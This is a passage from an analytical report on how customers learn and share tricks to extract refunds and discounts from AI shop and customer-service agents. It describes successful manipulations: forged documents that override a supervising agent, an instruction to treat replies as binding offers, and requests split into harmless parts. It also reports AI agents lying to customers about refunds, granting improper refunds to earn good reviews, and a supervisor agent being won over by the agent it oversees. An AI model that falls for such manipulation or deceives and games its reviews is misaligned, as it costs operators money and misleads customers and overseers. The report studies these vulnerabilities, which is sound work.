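| 60% | 65% | 84% |

In frequency-based copying, people copy a behavior based on how common it is, regardless of what it earns. Under the majority rule in the first column of results, a trick spreads only if more than half of customers already use it, so a trick that starts rare never reaches a break-even share of 5%. Under payoff-based copying, the trick's share nearly doubles at once.

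This assumes that people see a random sample of customers. On a forum about refund tricks, most posters presumably use them. If 80% of the posters a newcomer sees use a trick, a newcomer who copies the majority of three posters will adopt the trick 90% of the time, even if hardly any of the shop's other customers have heard of it.

### Sorting people by how they learn

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) tested whether people differ in whom they copy. Their 200 participants, mostly students in Groningen, played several games in groups of five. Each game had 20 rounds, and in each round participants chose between two options. Before choosing, they could pay a small fee to see up to four facts about the previous round, each being one person's choice or payoff. In almost 87% of requests, the participant asked either for the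 choices of all four others or for both the choice and the payoff of two of them.

Three of the games involved other people's choices, and 145 participants asked for information in each of them. Of these, 69 mainly asked about choices in all three, 23 mainly asked about success in all three, and the other 53 varied between games.

A month later the researchers brought back 160 participants and sorted them by how they had learned into 16 groups of frequency-based learners, eight groups of success-based learners and eight mixed groups. In one game, each player chose between earning more and benefiting the rest of the group. Frequency-based groups cooperated significantly more than success-based groups (p = 0.013) and earned more as a result. Mixed groups fell in between.

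In the first round, before anyone had information to act on, frequency-based learners cooperated 36% of the time and success-based learners 35%, so the gap opened during play. There were only eight success-based groups, though, and some of their 40 members must have fallen short of the strictest standard of consistency, since only 23 people met it. Imperfect sorting would probably make the measured gap too small.

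People who looked at payoffs behaved roughly as they do in models of payoff-based copying. The more the opposite choice had earned, the more likely they were to switch to it, whether they had been cooperating or defecting. When the difference in payoffs was small, they mostly kept their choice, whereas under the Fermi rule people switch half the time when payoffs are equal.

The frequency-based learners fit their model less well. Cooperators were more likely to continue if they saw others cooperating. But defectors who looked at the others' choices switched to cooperation 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw, compared with 16% for defectors who bought no information. Some of the gap between the groups therefore comes from defectors who switched for reasons unrelated to the majority's choices. People who behave like these participants might not eliminate a rare trick, as copying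 the majority would.

The number of success-based learners affects both how fast a trick spreads and how far. Suppose that only people like the 23 out of 145, or 16%, ever copy a rare trick. If r, the speed of spread in the contagion model, has the value that produced daily doubling when everyone could copy, the trick takes about 60 days instead of nine to reach 5% of interactions, which gives the operator much more time. But the trick still ends up at 16% of interactions, more than three times the break-even share, unless many of these people refuse to cheat.

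The estimate is rough, and probably too low for forum readers. Participants had to pay for information and bought it before only 36% of their choices, while reading a forum is free. People who visit a forum about refunds have also shown an interest in what earns money.

### Making success visible

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, varied what people could see while playing a public goods game. Participants could contribute up to 20 units each round. In the baseline, 288 people learned nothing about anyone between rounds. In other conditions, with 48 people each, people received information from within the group. Eight further conditions, with 24 people each, tested different kinds of social learning, including observing how successful individuals behaved.

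Information about other people never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when participants could see what successful players did. By the last round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every condition with information. In five of the eight social learning conditions, at least half of the participants gave nothing in that round.

The researchers conclude that participants preferred to copy successful players rather than common behavior. Successful players had contributed less, because a player who keeps more earns more whatever the group does. Each social learning condition had only 24 people, so the ranking among those conditions is less certain than the general decline.

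Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that in the baseline, where nobody could see what the others gave, people who had given more than their groupmates tended to give less next time, and people who had given less tended to give more. Even random changes tend to lead back toward the middle, because someone who contributes 19 units can go up by only one but down by as many as 19. A researcher who counts every move toward the group average as conformity will therefore overestimate conformity.

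Payoff-based copying has a similar problem, because people can also learn from their own results. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated such learning from copying by never showing anyone what another player had earned. They put 616 people in Switzerland into groups of four for nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% of the maximum to 18% among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. The latter decline was not significantly faster than with no information.

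Many of these participants seem to have misunderstood the game. Before playing with people, they played one round with computers that chose at random and kept no money. Contributing couldn't help anyone, yet 82% contributed something. Cooperation can therefore collapse without anyone copying a higher earner, if people gradually learn that giving costs them money. Such learning doesn't explain why cooperation fell furthest in the 2017 experiment when successful players were visible, but it makes a decline alone poor evidence of copying.

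Customers can learn from a refund agent in the same way, without reading a forum, when they exaggerate a complaint and get paid. Suppose that each day 0.5% of the customers who don't yet use a trick discover it for themselves. The trick reaches 5% in about ten days, almost the same time as in the example with daily doubling, but by day 14 only 7% use it, compared with 62% when people copy each other. The operator has about the same time to make the first repair in both cases, but being a few days late costs far more if the trick spreads by copying.

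### Copying among neighbors

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested copying more directly. Each of 144 participants in Brussels had four neighbors on a small grid and played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with them. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff, so defecting always earned a player one more point per neighbor than cooperating. Each point was worth two euro cents. In five groups, participants saw their neighbors' choices and earnings. In four others, they saw only the choices.

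Cooperation started at about 50% in both conditions and dropped to around 30% within ten rounds. One statistical test found no significant difference in cooperation between the conditions, but a regression did. The regression implies that about halfway through the game, people cooperated 33% of the time if they could see earnings and 40% if they couldn't. However, it treats all 7,200 choices as independent, even though they came from nine groups whose members were reacting to each other. Nine groups are too few to establish or rule out a difference of this size.

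The effect on individual choices is clearer. When neighbors had earned no more than the participant, the chance of switching was about 29%, whether or not participants could see earnings. When neighbors had earned 10 points more, it was about 44% for participants who could see earnings and 35% for those who couldn't. The increase among those who couldn't probably reflects their own poor results, so only the extra nine percentage points are evidence of copying. Grujić and Lenaerts add that people may have been reacting emotionally to being behind. Forum readers could feel the same way if they learned that other customers got their money back.

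Other experiments have found less evidence of imitation. In an earlier grid experiment, *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, Kirchkamp and Nagel gave some participants each neighbor's exact earnings and others only the average earnings of cooperators and defectors, and found no difference. Grujić and Lenaerts also list *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), among the experiments with no evidence of imitation. They call the evidence from the 400 players studied by Grujić and colleagues in 2012 borderline. Moody conditional cooperation, a rule that doesn't involve anyone's earnings, often fits such data better. People following it are more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbors just did, but mostly when they themselves cooperated in the last round.

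Whether people copy someone successful may also depend on whether they compete with that person. In a market game run by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, and described by Grujić and Lenaerts, participants imitated when they could see how well their own competitors did, rather than people in the same role in other markets. Customers of a refund agent are like people in different markets, because one customer's refund doesn't reduce another's. If the result carries over, they may feel less pressure to copy each other than competitors do.

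People can also respond to others' success by withdrawing help from them. In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, Wardil and Hauert (2016) let participants see what everyone earned and choose whom to help. Helping someone cost one token and gave the recipient two. About 60% of new help went to people who were earning less than the helper. When people withdrew help, they withdrew it from someone earning more than themselves in 59% to 67% of cases. No participant got ahead by giving less, because those who helped few people received help from few. Forum readers can't hold back a successful exploiter in this way. They could report the trick to the shop, but they would gain nothing by it and lose the chance to use the trick themselves.

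### From laboratory games to shared tricks

A post that describes a refund and shows the amount resembles the conditions in which participants saw what successful players did. *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, a pilot study, found that telling people what others had chosen reduced cooperation when payoffs were public but increased it when payoffs were private. So a post that leaves out the amount might do less harm, at least where most people are still honest.

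Advice can also make people more cooperative. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms*, had players of a public goods game leave written advice for the next group. When everyone heard the advice read aloud and knew that the others had heard it too, contributions averaged 64%, significantly more than without advice. Baum and Richerson, in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), passed advice along a series of groups of ten students, and the groups became better at coordinating to punish defectors.

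These results offer an operator little reassurance, because advisers in a public goods game want their successors to cooperate with each other. Customers who share a trick don't need other customers to cooperate, and the shop bears the loss. *Empirical evidence for the spread of cooperation through copying successful groups* reports that cooperation can spread when people see a more successful group, but the same difference applies. Groups in a public goods game do well if their members contribute, while the most successful group of refund customers may be the one that shares the most tricks.

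Defectors in almost all of these games took money from other participants. Taking it from a company may be easier, particularly when an AI handles the claim, since Americans reported less guilt about exploiting an AI. But a false refund claim, unlike defecting in these games, requires a lie, and people have to learn the trick first. Forum readers also see mostly successes, while the experimenters gave participants accurate information.

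None of these experiments lets people share tricks against an AI agent. One that did could give participants simulated orders, some damaged and some not, and let them keep whatever a refund agent in a made-up shop paid out. The agent would have one weakness, and one person in each group of 20 would know about it. Between rounds, groups would see different things:

- Nothing about other participants.
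- The number of people who had made false claims.
- Descriptions of what people had tried, without amounts.
- The same descriptions, with the amounts paid.

Comparing the last two conditions would isolate the effect of visible payoffs. The second condition would test whether people follow the majority, although they would have to find the weakness themselves. Half the groups could learn that the refunds came out of another participant's earnings, and the other half that they came from the research budget. The researchers would then fix the weakness after a set number of rounds and record how many people looked for another.

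Such an experiment would have to be large because people in a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. If the final share of exploiters typically varied by 25 percentage points between groups in the same condition, detecting a 20-point effect with 80% probability would take about 25 groups per condition, or 2,000 people in all. Testing whether it matters who pays would take more people. The main result would be an estimate of the growth rate r, which is currently an assumption in the contagion model.

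## Trials of AI shopkeepers and customer service agents

Several companies have let AI agents run small shops where customers bargained in a shared chat and could see what had worked for others. These trials had no control groups, and many customers were trying to break the agent. The trials still resemble that experiment more closely than the laboratory games do, because customers invented tricks and used them in front of each other.

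### The first phase of Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic.

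Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. Many other people then pointed to those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them, a simple case of social learning. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why the shop offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties, so the new policy may no longer have been in the text the model was working from.

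Exploitation accounts for only part of the shop's losses. The largest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost, because it quoted prices without looking anything up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. If an agent sells below cost to honest customers too, g is negative and generosity loses money even without exploiters. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

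Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the clearest case of one customer building on another's success. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than 500 users. On most days, users at each site tried several times to manipulate the agent. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer promptly asked for a thousand of these, and the agent gave him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

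The first customer's deal would have cost the shop $49, and the second customer's about $49,000. In the contagion model, the number of people using a trick changes, but L, the loss from each of them, is fixed. Here one copier would have cost the shop as much as a thousand people using the original trick, so a limit on credit per customer would have helped more than a fast repair.

Most of the potential losses never happened. During the same happy hour, the agent agreed to sell goods worth about $493,000 for $40, including a Tesla pickup for $1. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled orders. In another incident, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody got one because a person still had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs also found that reminding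 an agent of its profit goal helped counteract exploitative requests. Some of those reminders came from well-meaning customers, so a shared chat can speed up corrections as well as the spread of exploits.

### Better procedures and a supervising agent

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

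Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, to keep Claudius focused on profit. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Anthropic doesn't give the underlying counts, so the shop may have lost more money to concessions than before. Suppose the average discount was 25% and a refund returned the full price of a similar item. If the shop gave 100 discounts in the first phase, cutting them by 80% would have saved the equivalent of 20 full prices. If it also gave 10 refunds in that phase, tripling them would have cost another 20 full prices and cancelled the saving. Some of the extra refunds may have been for genuine problems, particularly as the business was growing.

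Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. In an interview for Latent Space's *Reality*, the founders of Andon Labs explain that Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and over a long exchange the two agents would come to share a view.

Claudius and its supervisor ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. If Claudius gave in to 30% of unjustified requests and an independent supervisor approved 30% of those, only 9% would succeed. If the supervisor instead approved eight in nine, about 27% would succeed, close to the 30% that would succeed without a supervisor.

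Anthropic credits the procedures with much of the improvement and thinks the supervisor may have done harm. But many things changed at about the same time, including how customers behaved. Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Another employee briefly became the shop's chief executive when Claudius confused a vote on the supervisor's name with an election for the job. According to Latent Space, this employee had recruited friends to vote.

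The contagion model leaves out boredom, but it is easy to add. If people using a trick lose interest at a rate s, and might take it up again later, the share grows at the rate

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x) − s × x

The trick now spreads only if r is greater than s. In the example where the number of users doubles daily, r is about 0.69 per day. If people lose interest after two days on average, s is 0.5. The trick then takes 33 days instead of nine to reach 5% of interactions, and levels off at 28%. Office workers who haggle for fun may well lose interest like this, but someone who earns $38 from each false claim has more reason to continue.

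### The Wall Street Journal trial

After several months, Anthropic's employees were testing Claudius less, so the company offered the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's account of the three-week trial in late 2025, which To Vima republished, begins with an older version of Claudius running on Sonnet 3.7. The machine had no locks or sensors, so it relied on people to pay. While only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, Claudius followed its rules strictly.

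The Journal then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. Claudius announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then it had lost more than $1,000, though the Journal later returned the PlayStation.

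After a week the newsroom got the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long returned with forged company documents, including the minutes of a board meeting that supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the documents on to Seymour, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

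The first giveaway lasted at most a week, but the shop lost nearly all its stock within days. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumes that Anthropic knew this would happen. Anthropic certainly chose the journalists to put the agent under pressure, so their behavior is weak evidence of how many ordinary customers would try the same thing.

### Why Claudius gave way

The larger number of users could explain the collapse even if users didn't copy each other. If each user independently has a 5% chance of finding an argument that breaks the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% with five users and 97% with 70.

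One successful trick was enough because it changed the shop's prices for everyone. In the contagion model, a trick has to pass from person to person. In the shop, the exploiter share could jump to nearly 100% at once, because anyone who took a free drink got a concession the operator had not intended, even if they had never spoken to Claudius. A refund normally goes to one customer, so a refund agent has the same weakness only if a conversation with one customer can change how it treats the others.

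The evidence for copying at the Journal is fairly weak. Stern describes people working in small groups to outsmart Claudius, so they probably shared ideas. But the three tricks that worked on Claudius were all different, and Long was responsible for two. The discounts at Anthropic and the thousandfold purchase of credit are better examples of people reusing what had worked for someone else.

The machine's novelty probably explains why so many people tried to exploit it, but not why they succeeded. Novelty also doesn't explain the second collapse well, because the journalists had been playing with the machine for over a week by then, and a single persistent reporter broke the newer version.

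Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, may have filled up. As messages accumulate, the model may lose track of its original goals and rules. More users also means more messages, so this explanation is hard to separate from the first one. Long's 140 messages alone could have had a similar effect.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the context window was the problem, giving each customer a separate conversation should make the agent stricter again. If the agent failed because 70 people tried more ideas than five people did, separate conversations would not stop someone from finding a trick, although they might stop it from affecting everyone. Latent Space reports that the second phase of Project Vend divided Claudius into parallel branches that shared some memory, mainly to handle many requests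 at once. A trial could compare 70 users in one channel with 70 in separate ones. Anthropic told Stern that Claudius had fewer guardrails than its public models, so the results might not apply to ordinary products.

### Success rates in a customer service benchmark

Agents sometimes give in to a user's first message. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Jingyu Zhang (2025) tested five models with 100 scripts covering 10 kinds of customer service. In each script, a user asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a waived fee, an unauthorized price cut or another person's records. The models had no tools and replied once. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as a success for the user. An agent could score 4 by agreeing to a request, even if it said it lacked the access to carry it out.

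| Type of service | User's success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline | 56% |
| Hotel front desk | 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare portal, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

The rates also differed greatly between models, after adjustment for the type of service and the judge.

| Model | User's success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.5% | 21–32% |
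| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16–26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 10–19% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6–12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 4–11% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so an operator can't assume that switching to a newer model will fix existing vulnerabilities. Dividing a request into parts that each look harmless was the most successful technique, with a success rate of 26%, while challenging the agent's instructions directly was the least successful, at 10%.

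An operator can't tell from these rates how much money it would lose. A promise from an agent without tools costs nothing, and an operator's software might block the payment anyway. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were also the two judges, so each graded its own replies, though they largely agreed on which techniques worked best. Many of the scripts use blunt orders or false claims of authority, while a typical refund cheat tells a believable story about a damaged parcel. The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents believe such stories.

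Testing only the first reply also doesn't measure the effect of persistence, which is how Long succeeded. If each script had an independent 6.5% chance of working on Claude Opus 4.1, someone who tried ten would have a 49% chance of at least one success. The real figure is probably lower, because scripts for the same type of service are likely to succeed or fail together.

### Whether a trick works on other models

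A trick that works on only one model can spread only among customers of businesses that use that model. Zhang reports average success rates without listing which scripts worked on which models, but the averages put some limits on how many scripts could have worked on more than one.

If about 26.5% of scripts worked on DeepSeek and 6.5% on Claude, then at most a quarter of the scripts that worked on DeepSeek could also have worked on Claude. The overlap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be anywhere from zero to 85%. The airline scripts must have transferred more. Their success rate across five models was 56%, so the average airline script worked on 2.8 models, which is possible only if at least 45% of the scripts worked on two or more. Across the whole benchmark, the average script worked on only about 0.8 models, which would be possible even if no script worked on more than one.

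If a trick that worked at one shop also works at another, many people may already know it, which leaves the second shop's operator less time to fix the problem. If tricks rarely transfer, each shop's customers have to find their own, which gives the operator more time. Even agents that run on the same model can differ in their instructions, tools and spending limits, and Zhang did not test how much these differences affect whether a trick transfers.

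The Journal trial suggests that people's skill at exploiting AI agents may carry over to new models better than any particular trick does. The newer version of Claudius resisted requests for lower prices for a while, but the reporter who had helped to break the old version found another way to exploit the new one. Changing the model may therefore stop a forum's readers from reusing an old trick but do little to stop the people who write the posts from finding new ones.

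### When the agent's memory does the copying

An agent that remembers past cases can spread a concession without help from users if it treats what it gave one customer as a precedent for the next. MemEvoBench, the memory benchmark by Xie and colleagues, includes a test of this in which the agent's memory contains small refunds that went smoothly and a user asks how to spend less time on minor disputes. In the benchmark's example of a failure, the agent recommends paying all claims below 15–20 yuan without investigation.

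Some Chinese platforms deliberately follow almost the same rule. Whether it is a mistake depends on the share of users who are exploiters and on how much an investigation costs. An agent that generalizes from a few past refunds has information on neither. Memory can also make an agent too strict. In another of the benchmark's customer service risks, the agent relies on forum posts about dishonest customers and proposes to reject every refund-only claim from people who return a lot of goods.

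Agents given feedback that favored shortcuts failed in 72% of cases in the first round, 85% in the second and 88% in the third. Without such feedback, the rates were 76%, 75% and 80%. The misleading memories were therefore harmful from the start, and the feedback made them more harmful. These rates are averages across nine models and all the benchmark's subjects, including health and finance. Each risk had only three test questions, too few to give a reliable rate for small refunds alone.

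Agents failed less often when they could correct their memories. In the question-and-answer tasks with biased feedback, GPT-5's third-round failure rate fell from 78% to 46% when it had a tool for revising misleading entries and could search the web. Safety instructions alone lowered it only to 65%.

In the benchmark, concessions did not carry over between real customers. In Project Vend, discounts did, but the customers brought them up themselves. If an agent's memory carried concessions over unprompted, the exploiter share could stay constant while each exploiter gained more. L would rise and the break-even share would fall, and an operator who monitored only the number of suspicious customers would not notice.

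### Shops and newer models in 2026

By 2026 the AI shopkeepers had become harder to exploit in some respects. Andon Labs cofounder Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his cofounder, Lukas Petersson, said the original vending machine was doing so well after six months that it had become slightly boring. The six-month mark would have fallen around the time of the Journal trial, when much the same agent was giving away its stock to different customers.

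Andon Labs then let about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune test a new agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. Its rejection of the letter is encouraging after the forged documents at the Journal, but Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was meant to obtain something illegal, which a model may refuse more firmly than a request for a free snack.

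Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. When dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. This is some evidence that many users can overload an agent even when nobody deceives it.

A shop open to the public gives better evidence of how ordinary customers behave. Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that Andon Market opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, with an agent called Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an employee says customers most consistently try to barter with Luna and ask for discounts. The article doesn't report how often they succeed. Visitors may come because an AI runs the shop, so they could be more inclined to test it than people who just want a refund.

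In simulations, some newer models have treated customers unfairly rather than too generously. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has a model run a vending business for a simulated year and scores the model by its final balance. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, but Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model lied to customers about refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did the same, but does not report this of Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record with an average of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

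Withholding refunds protects the operator from exploiters, but it also denies refunds to honest customers. In a simulation, the operator's balance reflects the resulting damage to the business only if disappointed customers buy less. When exploiters are rare, an operator that demands proof from everyone earns less than a generous one, and it would probably earn even less if its agent also refused customers who have proof.

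## Reported cases of customers extracting discounts and refunds from chatbots

Unlike Anthropic and Andon Labs with their AI shopkeepers, most businesses don't want people to test the chatbots on their websites. The clearest record of these businesses' customers copying each other comes from a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, in December 2023.

### Chevrolet of Watsonville

The dealer's chatbot came from Fullpath, which supplies hundreds of car dealers with chatbots built on ChatGPT. Chris White, a software engineer, was shopping for a car when he noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" in the chat window. To see how general the bot was, he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. According to VentureBeat, White posted about this on Mastodon. His screenshots went viral, and Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that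 large numbers of strangers soon joined in.

Most users asked the dealer's chatbot for things unrelated to buying a car, such as explaining the Communist Manifesto, solving an equation or chatting about films. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the bot to call every reply a binding offer, however ridiculous the question, and then got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The list price started at $58,195. Bakke posted the exchange on X as a joke, and it became the best known of these conversations, but he didn't get a car. Landymore writes that the bot agreed to such prices in more than one case, while VentureBeat mentions only Bakke's.

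These users copied each other, though not quite as the contagion model assumes. They learned from each other that the bot would go along with odd requests, then thought up their own. Nobody had earned any money. The reward was a funny screenshot, which is less amusing once everyone has seen a similar one, whereas a refund is worth as much to the thousandth claimant as to the first. The episode is therefore good evidence that a post can bring a crowd to a chatbot within days, but weak evidence of how many people would come for money. It also suggests that a post about a harmless weakness can lead others to an expensive one. White's program cost the dealer next to nothing, while Bakke's deal would have cost about $58,000.

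Users then tried the same chatbot at other dealers, and VentureBeat reports similar incidents there. A Gizmodo reporter who had seen people mention Quirk Chevrolet in Massachusetts tried its bot for the article *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*. The bot discussed Harry Potter and espionage and wrote a poem about Chevrolet before the service blocked the reporter.

Fullpath noticed the jump in conversations and took the bot off Watsonville's website, and other dealers began to disable theirs. Fullpath also released an update that it said would detect and ban pranksters automatically. All of this happened within about a week, according to Gizmodo. Because the dealers shared a vendor, one update could protect them all. But Fullpath was alerted by the amount of traffic, which one customer quietly working on a discount would not have produced.

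Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said the company's logs showed most of the pranksters had failed, some after hours of trying. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and none of the three reports gives the number of attempts. Even an exact failure rate would cover every kind of silly request, so a dealer couldn't use it to work out how often people who asked for a lower price got one.

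Similar weaknesses still turn up. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Chipotle's AI agent went off task in March 2026 and answered coding questions, using the restaurant chain's computing time. In the same article, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap says it shut down its agent as soon as it learned the agent had confirmed a price increase that was really a typo. Shutting an agent down is the quickest way for an operator to stop every trick, but honest customers lose the service too.

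### An 80% discount in Britain

On February 6, 2026, the owner of a small British business asked for advice on a legal forum on Reddit. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the owner at length. The business's chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had worked well for over six months. Then one customer talked to it for an hour, first getting it to demonstrate its arithmetic, then asking it to calculate percentages off an imaginary order, and pretending to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

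The checkout rejected the code. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer placed an order of more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit, and put the code in the comments. When the owner canceled the order, the customer threatened to sue. The owner returned the deposit.

If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer was trying to save about £6,400. The chatbot would have had to earn the owner about £35 a night for six months to cover that discount. The owner avoided the loss because the bot had no control over the checkout and someone read the order before sending the goods.

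Both articles rely on the owner's post, so this is a single unverified account, and the customer might tell it differently. Neither article mentions anyone repeating the trick. The owner, rather than the customer, made it public, and the articles don't name the business, so their readers wouldn't know where to try it.

### Refund cases

Stories about refund agents are harder to check. In one story identified by IBM, a customer persuaded an AI service agent to give an improper refund, then left a positive public review. The agent then approved other refunds outside the company's policy to get more good reviews. Future Humanism's account does not name the company, and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* attributes the story to a CNBC report by Barbara Booth.

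If the story is accurate, the trick could spread without customers sharing it. The review acted as feedback to the agent, much like the simulated feedback that made agents less careful in the memory benchmark. To fix this, the operator would have had to stop rewarding the agent for good reviews or stop letting it approve refunds outside the policy, since banning the first customer would not have been enough.

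binarybourbon (2025) tells of a company whose AI system approved 8,432 refunds outside its guidelines. The chief executive decided to honor them all, and 127 customers, or 1.5%, gave theirs up voluntarily. The story names no company, so it can't carry much weight as evidence of how customers behave.

### Honest customers whom chatbots misled

Articles about chatbot exploits often include *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, although Jake Moffatt did not exploit the chatbot. On November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people traveling because of a death in the family. The bot answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after the date of the ticket, even if they had already flown. The web page it linked to said that passengers could not apply after flying. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within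 a week, but the airline refused.

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline employee admitted on February 8, 2023 that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. That was 89 days after the conversation, far longer than Fullpath took to respond to many pranksters. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

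Other honest customers have had similar trouble. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, reports that after an employee's miscommunication, a Toronto dealer's chatbot mistook what a customer still owed on his car for the price the dealer would pay. The customer didn't know he was negotiating with a bot. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a home-warranty company whose bot had been running for about a week when it promised a customer money for a new air conditioner. Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?* covers a case involving a canceled vacation.

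| Company | What the chatbot told the customer | What the customer received |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Bereavement fares were available after travel | Damages, 15 months later |
| Home-warranty company, 2024 | The company would pay $3,000 | The money, after a state agency stepped in |
| Expedia, date not given | A $3,519 package was fully refundable for 24 hours | Half the money |
| BMW Toronto, 2026 | The dealer would pay C$27,162.79 for the car | The full offer, after CBC News called |

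These costs come from the chatbot's wrong answers, so an operator would face them even if no customer tried to exploit it. Demanding more proof from customers wouldn't reduce the costs.

### How liability affects the loss from each exploit

If an agent can only make promises, L depends on how often the operator has to keep them. If a dealer had to hand over a Tahoe every time someone talked its chatbot into selling one for $1, L would be about $58,000. With the earlier gain of $2 from each honest customer, the break-even share would be one exploiter in 29,000 interactions. If the dealer had to honor only one such promise in a hundred, L would average about $580 and the break-even share would be about one in 290.

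Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. But Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to have reasonably relied on a false statement and suffered a loss as a result. Bakke, who had dictated the bot's words, would struggle to show either. The British customer would also find it hard, having got the deposit back. This kind of claim therefore protects honest customers much better than it protects exploiters.

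Under contract law, a promise can bind a company even if the customer hasn't lost anything yet. In the BMW case, the customer had answered the bot's offer by asking for more. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, written for Ontario car dealers, argues that this amounted to rejecting the offer, so there was no enforceable contract. A lawyer CBC News consulted thought the customer could reasonably believe there was a deal, because the bot had arranged a time to meet and "lock it in".

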